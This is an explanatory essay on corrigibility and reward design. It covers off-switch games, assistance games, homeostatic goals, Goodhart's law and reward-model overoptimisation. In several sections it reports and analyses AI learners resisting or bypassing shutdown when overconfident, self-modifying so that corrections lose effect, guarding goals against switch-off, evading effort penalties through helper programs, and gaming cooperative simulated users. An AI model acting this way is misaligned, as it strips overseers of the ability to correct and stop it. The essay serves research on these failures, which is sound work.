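| The learner's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −8 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to someone who never errs | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Defer to someone who errs with probability p | 10(1 − p) | −8p | 5 − 9p |

Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is worth 5, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. If she makes the wrong choice with probability p, deferring is worth 5 − 9p, which beats acting only when p is below 4/9. At p = 1/2, her decision is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth 0.5, halfway between acting (1) and switching off (0). A switch that lightning might trip would be equally useless, since lightning carries no information about whether the action is good.

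Now suppose the learner is certain that the action is worth +1. Acting is worth 1, as before. Deferring to a person who never errs is also worth 1, since she will always allow the action, so the learner gains nothing by asking. If she errs with any probability p > 0, deferring is worth 1 − p, and the learner does better to act without asking.

Both learners expect the same value from acting, so they differ only in what they could find out. If a standard reinforcement learner can never learn more about the reward, it can replace its uncertainty with the average reward and behave just as well. But a person who can switch the learner off gives it a way to learn more, and a designer who keeps only the average removes the learner's reason to consult her.

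*The Off-Switch Game* shows that a learner never does worse by deferring to a rational person, and does strictly better if it gives some probability both to its action being good and to its being bad. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, using a model where the learner has to estimate the person's tastes from her choices and she sometimes errs. They find that a learner will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her utility.

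However, deference is not always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it can be fairly sure what it ought to do, and the toddler's decisions provide almost no evidence about whether it is driving well.

Making the learner as uncertain as possible encourages it to defer to people, but also makes it less useful. For example, a writing assistant that asked for approval of every comma would be easy to correct but too tedious to be useful. In their simulations, the learner was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, and exaggerated uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

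### A wrong model of people, or of the goal

The learner has to estimate p and may get it wrong. In the example above, suppose people err 5 per cent of the time but the learner estimates 50 per cent. It will act on its own and earn 1, when deferring would have earned 4.55. If people err 50 per cent of the time but the learner estimates 5 per cent, it will defer and earn 0.5 instead of 1. With these payoffs, the learner loses about seven times as much by underrating people as by overrating them.

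Overrating people can cause a different problem, because a learner that expects perfectly efficient behaviour may be unable to tell one goal from another. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The person wants either shape A or shape B. From the current position, someone building A alone would have to put the next block at the side, while someone building B could equally well put it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person chooses as if she were building alone. If it starts with probability b that she wants A and sees her put a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

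b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

With b at one quarter, this comes to 0.4, so the robot still favours B and completes it. If she puts the block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants B and completes it by adding the block at the side. If b starts below one third, no move will get her shape A.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that expects the person to choose her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, because that move is unambiguous, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean A. They prove that for a certain class of games, this identifies the goal in one step, whatever the robot believed at first. One objection is that a person who wanted B might put the block at the side without meaning anything by it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot is at least more responsive to what people do, which gives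 people more control over the outcome. That seems right for someone who can see how the robot reacts and adapt to it, but their test was a simple block-building example, which doesn't show how often ordinary users would send the wrong message.

A more basic objection is that the learner may misunderstand what is valuable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a learner choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one system in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the learner computes 2 + 52θ instead. This faulty learner is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but it prefers the risky action under both values, so nothing people tell it about θ can change its choice. It causes the loss of 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, which makes the whole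 arrangement worse than having no learner.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the learner itself decides whether to obey, because a faulty learner has no incentive to obey. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can order the safe action first and then order a shutdown if the learner disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. This still fails if the learner can find a route that avoids the switch. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separate module that engineers can verify, and that the learner should have no incentive to remove it.

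*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a related design that gives the learner separate rewards in strict order of priority, with those for shutdown and safety ahead of the reward for the task. A programmer could still make a sign error in one of the safety rewards, but there is less to check in them than in a full description of what people want. Carey's objection narrows the case for uncertainty but does not defeat it. Uncertainty gives a learner reason to accept correction on questions its designers left open, but people need another way to stop it when the designers have built in a wrong answer.

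### When the learner has become sure

Even a learner with a correct model has less reason to defer as it learns. In the next table, the action is still worth +10 or −8, but the probability the learner assigns to +10 varies. The last column shows how often the person can err before the learner does better by bypassing her.

| Probability of +10 | Act at once | Defer to someone who errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which deferring wins |
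|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4.1 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 8.02 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 8.90 | 0.8% |

Once the learner is 90 per cent confident, it overrules a person who is right nine times in ten. If its probabilities are accurate, she should want this, because her mistakes would do her more harm than the learner's. But the learner will overrule her just as readily if its confidence is misplaced, and so ignore the objection that might have revealed the error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that their result assumes the person is the learner's only source of information about the goal. If it has other sources, the learner might have reason to disable the switch, study those sources, and then decide for itself.

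The standard definition of the game treats θ as fixed, which makes overconfidence more likely. Suppose each request from one user favours a formal style over an informal one by three to one. After 20 such requests, the odds that she prefers formal letters are about 3.5 billion to one. If she then starts applying to companies where everyone writes informally, it will take 20 contrary requests to bring the odds back to even. A designer can prevent this by making the learner allow for changes in goals. If it assumes a 2.5 per cent chance before each request that her preference has switched, three contrary requests are enough for it to rate an informal preference as more likely. The drawback is that the learner always remains slightly uncertain, even about users whose tastes stay the same.

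### Several people with different goals

The game described so far has one person. With several people, someone has to decide how to weigh their goals against each other, and more evidence will not settle that. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) notes that the impossibility theorems of voting theory apply here, and that people may behave strategically to mislead the learner.

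For example, suppose two partners in a firm use the assistant to write a job advertisement. Ana prefers a short one by 2 points and Ben prefers a long one by 3, so an assistant that tries to maximise the total should write the long one. But if Ana can persuade it that she prefers the short one by 4 points, it will write the short one, and the partners will be a point worse off in total. An assistant that takes her behaviour as honest evidence is easy to exploit like this.

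Fickinger and colleagues examine whether the problem could be limited if lying required a sacrifice. In their game, people show what they want by choosing options for themselves before the learner acts, so anyone who wants to mislead it has to accept a worse option first. If Ana could signal a strong preference only by spending an hour rewriting the advertisement, and she valued that hour at more than 2 points, she would not exaggerate. Behaviour that requires a sacrifice is therefore better evidence than a click, but relying on it favours people who have time to spare. This approach also does nothing for people who are not players, such as the employers who have to read the weekly assistant's letters.

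A single person can have conflicting goals too. An applicant may want a letter that is both modest and impressive, and be unable to say which matters more. Benavoli and colleagues extend their model to people with several utilities, for whom some options are not comparable. A learner that fit a single ranking to such a person's choices would treat their indecision as a mistake.

### Complying without learning

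In the cases so far, the learner updated properly on whatever evidence it accepted. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a learner able to alter its own learning process could keep behaving well while losing the ability to take correction. A system has this ability, which they call "teachability", if new information from people can still alter its internal hypotheses and later decisions after any change it may make to itself.

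A learner could stop responding to correction in three ways. It might discard distinctions that do not help with its main task, such as the one between an exaggeration and a lie, and then be unable to interpret a correction about lying. It might give correction less weight relative to success at the task. Or it might adopt a rule of rejecting any change to itself that would make it easier to correct. All three can happen without hostility towards people, because if corrections tend to lower the learner's score, changes that weaken their effect will tend to raise it.

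Suppose an assistant that can edit its own training procedure makes five edits, each halving the weight given to corrections. A correction now has about 3 per cent of its original effect. The assistant still passes the company's old tests because its behaviour on everything it learned earlier is unchanged. When the company tells it to stop inventing degrees, it complies but starts inflating job titles, because it has stored the correction as an exception without learning the general point about honesty.

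This is worse than the overconfidence in the previous example. Enough contrary requests would have corrected the assistant that was sure about formal letters, but more feedback may not help a learner that has stopped treating feedback as informative.

Wang and colleagues support the argument with what they call a toy experiment. They trained two copies of a classifier on artificial data, stopping one at a fixed budget and letting the other continue. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. They then gave both the same limited set of corrections and measured how much each improved on examples held back from the correction. The copy that had stopped early improved by 0.50 percentage points and the other by 0.44. Since the reported variation around each figure is more than 0.3 points, this is weak evidence even for the narrow claim that longer training reduces the effect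 of correction. Neither copy modified itself, so the experiment does not test whether a learner would modify itself to raise its score.

The argument is still useful because it identifies something a company can measure. Wang and colleagues propose giving each new version a fixed batch of corrections and checking how much its behaviour changes, including in cases the batch did not cover. A learner should reject any change to itself that reduces this response below a set level. They add that the check must be kept where the learner cannot edit it, as Carey concluded about the off switch.

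### Tests with language models and simulated users

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models, mostly to decide when an assistant should ask what the user means. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) treat this as an assistance game in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model write several guesses about what the user wants and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better its next action would be after each answer. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

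The researchers tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a set of household tasks in which the assistant has to discover the user's preferences. Without extra training, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models did not show the same judgement, and they asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

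In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR often answered at once when users could correct the answer after seeing it. This can be sensible. Suppose a letter in the right style is worth 10 to the user, the assistant has an even chance of guessing the style, and having to answer a question or correct a draft reduces that value by 1. Asking first is then worth 9, while drafting first is worth 9.5 on average, because the user has to correct only half the drafts. This holds only if a wrong action is easy to reverse, so an assistant that is about to send the letter to an employer should still ask.

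Laidlaw and colleagues ran the largest test of a full assistance game in the computer game Minecraft, without a language model. They trained an assistant to help people build houses without telling it which of more than 10^400 possible designs they wanted. The assistant reduced the actions a simulated builder needed from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced them only to 241. Real players rated the two assistants 3.1 and 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, and an expert human helper 4.0. The researchers did not compare their method with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game.

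They also measured how much the model of the person matters. Simulated builders that maximised their reward completed about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, whereas real people completed 25 per cent. Builders that only imitated recordings of people were too slow, at about 9 per cent. Builders that combined imitation with planning reached 26 per cent, and assistants trained with them generally worked best with other simulated builders.

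For conversation, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play the user and another judge whether the assistant has met the user's hidden goal. Related methods already train assistants with simulated users. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), for instance, tells the assistant how heavily the number of questions and the length of its answer are penalized, so that it can learn to adjust to different penalties.

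But the simulated user can itself become a proxy. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that an assistant in training soon settled on repeatedly asking whether the user had anything to add. The simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed another part of its hidden goal each time. The researchers had to train with a stricter simulated user to stop this. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that assistants trained against a role-playing model may fail with real people. REVOIR's users were also simulated, although its designers gave the assistant a different model of the user from the one that tested it. Before relying on such a method, the company behind the weekly assistant should try it with paying customers and record how often their answers to the assistant's questions change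 the draft.

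## Giving the learner targets it can overshoot

A user who asks the weekly assistant for a shorter letter has some length in mind, and the assistant can make the letter too long or too short. It can also change too little of her draft to be of help, or so much that the letter stops sounding like her and she gets no practice. A learner that earns a point for every improved sentence will keep rewriting long after she would have liked it to stop.

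A homeostatic objective gives the variable a set-point, so the goal itself defines where to stop. The name comes from homeostasis, the body's regulation of conditions such as temperature and blood sugar.

### Reward as a reduction in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, used this idea to explain how animals learn what to eat and drink. They describe an animal's internal state by several variables h_i, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set-point h*_i. The animal's drive D is its distance from the set-points,

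D = (Σ |h*_i − h_i|^n)^(1/m),

where n and m determine how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

If a single variable has a target of 100 and a level of 90, and n and m are both 1, the drive is 10. Adding 10 to the level reduces the drive to zero, which gives a reward of 10. Adding another 10 raises the level to 110 and the drive back to 10, which gives a reward of −10. The learner's total reward is then zero, whereas a learner that received a point for each unit consumed would have 20 points and a reason to consume more.

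If n is larger than m and both are above 1, the formula also ranks needs by urgency. Let n be 4 and m be 2, and suppose an animal is 10 units short of food. If it has no other need, eating 10 units gives a reward of 100. If it is also 20 units short of water, the same meal gives a reward of only about 12, while drinking 10 units gives about 271.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that a learner maximising this reward will also keep its deviations from the set-points as small as possible, provided it discounts later rewards. The argument is short if time moves in steps. When each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the rewards add up to

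D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + γ²D_3 + …).

The learner cannot change its starting drive D_0, so it can raise the total only by lowering its later deviations. If γ equals 1, the term in brackets drops out, and the total depends only on where the learner starts and ends. A learner at 90 would then earn 10 whether it went straight to 100 or went to 300 first. With γ at 0.9, the direct route still earns 10, but the detour earns −10. A designer who doesn't want safety to depend on a discount rate can instead penalize the learner for its deviation at every step.

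The proof also requires the learner to estimate the effect of each outcome without bias. Animals estimate food's effect from its taste, before they digest it. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why saccharin is attractive even though it has no calories, and why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths but not one that put the same amount directly into their stomachs. The assistant could make a similar mistake if it measured how much it had rewritten by counting changed words, because replacing "assisted" with "led" changes only one word but substantially changes the claim.

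Even a learner with good estimates can overshoot when it acts on a prediction. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and always preceded it with the same cue. Over eight days the animals learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared, and the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

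A penalty that grows with distance from the set-point gives the learner an early warning. Keramati and Gutkin simulated a learner that began 30 units from its set-point, had no prior knowledge, and could move one unit at a time. In a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units from the set-point. Among 100,000 such learners, over 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. They learned to avoid extremes without having to visit them. This depends on the small steps, because a learner that could change the level by 1,000 in one action would get no warning. Researchers have since used homeostatic rewards in larger models, as in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which keeps the discount factor strictly below 1.

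### Goals with no natural limit

Some goals, such as a company's savings, have no level at which more becomes worse. A designer can give these a concave utility, in which each extra unit adds less than the one before. The logarithm, a common choice, makes going from 100 to 200 worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

The shape of the curve matters most when goals compete. Suppose a learner can divide 10 units of effort between accuracy and style, and each unit produces 3 points of accuracy or 2 points of style.

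| Effort on accuracy and style | Points for each | Sum of points | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 30 and 0 | 30 | −∞ |
| 9 and 1 | 27 and 2 | 29 | 3.99 |
| 5 and 5 | 15 and 10 | 25 | 5.01 |
| 1 and 9 | 3 and 18 | 21 | 3.99 |

A learner that maximises the sum of points for accuracy and style will neglect style completely. If the designer gives style more weight, the learner still neglects it until the weights reach one exact ratio, where every division of effort scores the same. Beyond that ratio, it neglects accuracy instead. The sum of the logarithms of the two scores is highest when effort is divided equally. The designer has to take the logarithm of each score before adding, because the logarithm of the total is still highest when style gets no effort.

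*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) applies the standard economic idea that adding goals up is right only if they are perfect substitutes, meaning that more of one fully makes up for less of another. Left and right shoes are the opposite case, since a second left shoe is almost worthless to someone with only one right shoe. Pihlakas recommends set-points for needs and safety limits, and diminishing returns for open-ended goals such as profit.

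Squared penalties and logarithmic gains work well together. Suppose a learner loses points equal to the square of its deviation from a safety target and gains points equal to the natural logarithm of its profit. If it deviates by 5, it loses 25 points and would have to multiply its profit by about 72 billion to make up for them. If it gained one point per unit of profit instead, 25 more units would be enough.

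Concave utility protects only the goals included in the formula. If employers' trust in cover letters is missing from it, a learner that balances accuracy and style may still use up that trust. The logarithm also has no upper limit, so the learner always gains by doubling everything it has.

### Learners in a grid world

Pihlakas built small test environments to see whether standard learners could handle such goals. In each, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid looking for food and, in some versions, drink. He trained three common reinforcement-learning algorithms, each with three network designs, for about a million steps and then tested them on layouts they had not seen. He repeated this 100 times. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played through text descriptions, but only once per environment. For comparison, he added a random agent and one that followed hand-written rules.

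| Task | Random moves | Best trained learner | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, where more is always better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food, within a healthy range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, each within a healthy range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The best learners matched the hand-written rules when more food was always better, but did about as badly as moving at random when the agent could have too much of it. Keeping the layout fixed between training and testing raised the best score on the second task only to −72.91.

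These scores don't show that the agents overate, though. GPT-4o mini scored exactly −92.75 on the second task, as did two of the trained learners when the layout was fixed, and all three scored exactly twice that when they also needed drink. Such different systems are unlikely to get identical scores unless they do the same thing throughout, and they may have starved. The grid world does show that ordinary training methods had trouble learning a goal that penalizes both too little and too much.

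The hand-written rules also did badly on another task, where food grew back more slowly the less of it was left. They scored 0.64, while the random agent scored 9.04. The random agent took a while to find any food, which gave the food time to spread.

### BioBlue

In a grid world, an agent may fail because it can't find its way. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025, revised February 2026) removed this difficulty by presenting similar problems as plain numbers. It tested two language models, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. At each step the model was given the current amounts and replied with how much to harvest or consume, in whole numbers from zero up. It then received a reward, with a separate figure for each objective where there were two. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps in each of four environments.

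| Environment | How the amounts change at each step | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | New stock = stock left after the harvest + regrowth, up to a ceiling; less stock means less regrowth, and none means no regrowth | Harvest steadily without running the stock down |
| One homeostatic variable | New level = old level + consumption + random change | Stay near the target |
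| Two homeostatic variables | The same rule for each variable separately | Keep both near 100 |
| Two unbounded objectives | New total = old total + harvest, with at most 10 units per step to divide between them | Balance the totals, because each extra unit of the same objective earns less |

In the two homeostatic environments, the model received no penalty while the level was within a tolerance band around the target. Supplies were unlimited, but the model couldn't consume a negative amount, so after an overshoot it could only consume nothing and wait for random changes to bring the level down.

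Both models handled one homeostatic variable well. Failures were rare, and none turned into a runaway.

With two variables, both models repeatedly pushed one of them far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini played sensibly for about forty steps, then added to the second variable at almost every step although it was already too high. That variable finished 227 above its target. In another run, the additions grew from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually 325. The second variable ended 10,978 above its target of 100, while the first stayed within a few units of its own. In milder failures, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose only 0 or 7 for long stretches of one run, and sometimes a model let a variable drift without correcting it.

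In the environment with two unbounded objectives, both models tended to put everything into one. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with a fairly even division, but by the eleventh step it was giving all ten units to the first objective, and it did so until the end, when the totals were 1,076 and 154. If utility were logarithmic, the next unit of the neglected objective would have added seven times as much utility as another unit of the favoured one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also tried adding a sentence to the instructions saying that it is better to balance the two. This improved performance, but GPT-4o mini still finished one such run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

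Neither Claude 3.5 Haiku nor GPT-4o mini settled on a steady harvest of the renewable resource. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much for the stock to recover properly. GPT-4o mini repeated a pattern of 2, 3 and 4 units, although the instructions asked it to avoid large variations, and in one run it kept doing so long after the stock had recovered.

The models often failed after a period of competent play, with their context windows (the text they can take in at once) still far from full. So they seem to have understood the task, and a short test would have missed the problem. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may increasingly copy its own recent actions or fall back on a habit of treating more as better. They also suspect that training rewards which add objectives together encourage models to pick one objective, and they point out that Bai and colleagues weighted helpfulness and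 harmlessness linearly.

Copying seems the more likely explanation for the most extreme run. The model's additions rose by five each time, like a number sequence, and it kept extending the pattern while its deviation, and so its penalty, grew. Researchers could test this by deleting the record of earlier moves, which the model doesn't need for these tasks. If the runaways stopped, a developer could prevent them by showing the model only the current levels.

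Both models were small when they came out in 2024 and are now well behind the leading ones, and nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models. Pihlakas and Kuriakose printed excerpts of failures without overall rates, so the paper shows what can go wrong more clearly than how often it does. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model will keep to a set-point just because its instructions contain one. Their proposed remedy, training language models on concave rewards, is still a hypothesis.

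### An agent that keeps checking

Pihlakas argues that bounded goals lower the stakes of optimisation and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. This is plausible for a learner that regulates well and knows exactly how far it is from its target, because once it has reached the target, pushing further makes things worse.

A real learner is never quite certain that it has reached its target, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom bases an objection on this in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one of the book's chapters, explains that an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips will always value becoming surer that there are ten over stopping.

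Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent is 99 per cent sure after its first count. If each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the first recount adds 0.009 to the expected value, the second 0.0009, and so on without ever reaching zero. If recounting carries no penalty, the agent should recount forever. It should also build better cameras, and more computers to check the cameras. Capping the goal's value at 1 doesn't limit the resources the agent may use to get closer to 1.

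A set-point that the learner must maintain makes this worse, because the learner must also prevent future deviations from it. An agent that must keep 100 paperclips in a bin has some reason to guard the bin against any thief or flood, and against anyone who might switch the agent off. An unreachable set-point would have a similar effect even without uncertainty, because the agent would always have a shortfall to reduce.

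### Tolerance bands and thresholds

One reply is to widen the target into a band, as *BioBlue* did. Suppose a gauge reads 100, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 units. On that reading alone, the chance that the true level is between 99 and 101 is 38 per cent. The chance that it is between 95 and 105 is about 99 per cent, and averaging four independent readings raises this to more than 99.999 per cent. An agent therefore needs only a few readings to be nearly certain that the level is inside the band. But some doubt remains, so an agent that loses nothing by checking still has a reason to continue.

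To remove that reason, a designer can put the tolerance on the probability of success and have the agent accept any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance. The agent then gains nothing from a recount. This assumes the agent's probability estimates are accurate, since an overconfident agent will stop too early.

A threshold also leaves the agent indifferent between everything that passes it. Counting the paperclips once and building a fortress around them both pass, so the agent has no reason to prefer the counting. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a small example of what this can lead to. Three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent picks at random among those worth at least 3. Suppose that two of the outcomes require the agent to stay switched on, and the third requires it to let people switch it off. Two of the six possible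 orders make it certain to stay on, and the other four make it equally likely to stay on or allow the shutdown, so no order makes shutdown the more likely result.

The example counts outcomes and assumes that every order of values is equally likely. Designers don't choose values that way, and they could deliberately give the shutdown a high value. Still, a threshold alone doesn't steer the agent towards the modest plan. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the better part of a set of ordinary actions, addresses this by restricting which plans the agent considers.

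### Costs on effort

Penalizing effort gives the agent a reason to prefer the modest plan. If each recount carries a penalty of 0.001, the agent will make the first, which adds 0.009, and skip the second, which would add only 0.0009. Even if success were worth a million instead of 1, the agent would stop after seven recounts.

Diminishing returns of this kind are common. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) models a decision-maker that draws a limited number of options at random and takes the best. If the options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of m draws is worth m/(m + 1) on average. The average is 0.5 for one draw and 0.9 for nine, but reaching 0.99 takes 99 draws. If each draw subtracts 0.01 from the final value, the decision-maker should stop at nine.

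The penalty has to be large enough for the stakes, and some doubts are much harder to remove than doubt about a miscount. Guarding against a rare theft might take years of work for each small gain in safety, and an agent with enough at stake would do that work unless the penalty outweighed the gain.

A more serious problem is that the agent may avoid the penalty. If it is penalised only for its own effort, it can start a second program that has no penalty and leave the fortress to that program. The designer has to penalise the agent for everything it sets in motion, including rented computers and the actions of other programs, which requires tracing those actions back to the agent. Pihlakas plans to test this with an agent that can create two kinds of helper, well-behaved ones and runaway optimisers, and has to learn to create only the well-behaved kind.

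Some hope that giving an agent many goals can replace an explicit penalty, because building the fortress would leave less time for everything else. This works if the goals compete for the same scarce resources. An agent that can delegate using few resources may be able to build the fortress and pursue its other goals too.

Current language models also have trouble accounting for the resources they use. *SimulCost* (2026) tests how well models choose settings for physics simulations, where a finer resolution takes more computing time. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that the models often chose settings far finer than the required accuracy called for. On average, the models were less efficient when the tolerance was wide than when it was narrow, because they put unnecessary work into easy problems. They also made the opposite mistake, accepting a result as soon as it converged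 and ignoring other signs of trouble. A designer who adds a tolerance band and a penalty for resource use should therefore measure whether the learner responds to them.

### Rules for stopping

A stopping rule limits the work directly. The company could have the assistant check each letter twice against the user's CV and then hand it over, even if some doubt remains. This works even if the assistant's probabilities are wrong or its goal has no upper limit, which makes it the most dependable of the three replies. But like Carey's off switch, it has to be enforced by something the assistant can't alter, and it has to cover any program the assistant starts.

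An agent's goal should end when its task does. An agent that must deliver ten paperclips by Friday has no reason to care what happens to them on Saturday. If its goal is for the paperclips to exist forever, a Friday deadline gives it a reason to build defenses for them before Friday.

The agent also has to stop in a safe state, because a half-finished money transfer might do harm in a way that an unfinished letter doesn't. Some tasks have no end. A heating system can't switch off for good, so its designer has to limit how much fuel it may burn in a day. The house may then fall below its set-point on the coldest day of the winter, and the designer has to decide beforehand how cold it may get before someone is allowed to raise the limit.

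## Limiting how hard the learner pursues the signal

A learner with a set-point can stop once it reaches it, but many proxies have no set-point. A higher score from a reward model always counts as better, so an assistant trained on that score will keep raising it for as long as training continues. The company can still limit how far the assistant departs from its ordinary behaviour to raise it.

A limit might help because choosing drafts by their score also selects for the reward model's mistakes, and the mistake in the winning draft grows as the selection gets harder. Suppose the assistant writes several drafts of each letter and sends the user the one that the reward model scores highest. Each score is the draft's true quality plus an error, which vary independently and are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The winner among ten drafts will score about 2.2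 points above average, made up of 1.1 points of quality and 1.1 of error. The winner among a thousand will score about 4.6 points above average, made up of 2.3 points of quality and 2.3 of error.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The better-known form of Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this breakdown can happen.

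Regressional Goodhart is the one in the example above, where selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height does help, but the tallest candidates will usually not be the best players. No inexact measure escapes this, though it is fairly harmless if the errors are well behaved. With normal distributions, the share of a high score that reflects true quality is

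Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

which was one half for the letters. The share stays the same however high the score goes, so harder selection disappoints but still improves the letters.

Errors with heavy tails are more dangerous. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a trick phrase that adds 20 points to its score without improving its quality. The trick will rarely appear in a batch of ten drafts, but about ten drafts in a batch of ten thousand will contain it, and the winner will be one of those ten. Its quality will be about 1.1 points above average, as if the assistant had written only ten drafts, while an accurate score would have picked out a far better one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest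 scores.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the learner into conditions where the old relationship between the signal and the goal no longer holds. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep raising its score as answers get longer, and the learner will then write answers much longer than any in that data. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

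In causal Goodhart, the intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A builder who chooses windmill sites by measured wind speed may understand perfectly how wind produces power, but if he puts many windmills in one place, they will slow the wind and his measurements will no longer apply.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a story, possibly a legend, in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to collect the reward.

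Limiting how strongly a learner optimises a signal mostly helps with extremal Goodhart failures and heavy-tailed errors, where moderate selection helps but extreme selection harms. It does little when changing the signal doesn't affect the goal, as when someone turns a windmill to make wind, or when people game the signal, as when they breed cobras to collect a bounty. Those problems call for a different signal or different incentives.

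### The over-optimisation curves

To say how much selection is too much, one needs a measure of how far the learner has moved. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the learner's original distribution of replies, π₀, and its new one, π:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The sum runs over all possible replies y, and the logarithm is natural. If the learner behaves exactly as before, the divergence is zero. If it keeps only the better half of its usual replies and doubles the probability of each, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Keeping only the best hundredth gives log 100, or about 4.6.

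Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure at OpenAI to map how true reward rises and falls. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. A GPT-3 model wrote pairs of replies, and the researchers marked the reply that the gold model scored higher as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised replies against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

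They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and the proxy picks one, as with the drafts above. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score in best-of-n sampling followed

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over the original model, α sets how fast the score first rises, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, it looks like this:

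| Drafts to choose from (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 0.94 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

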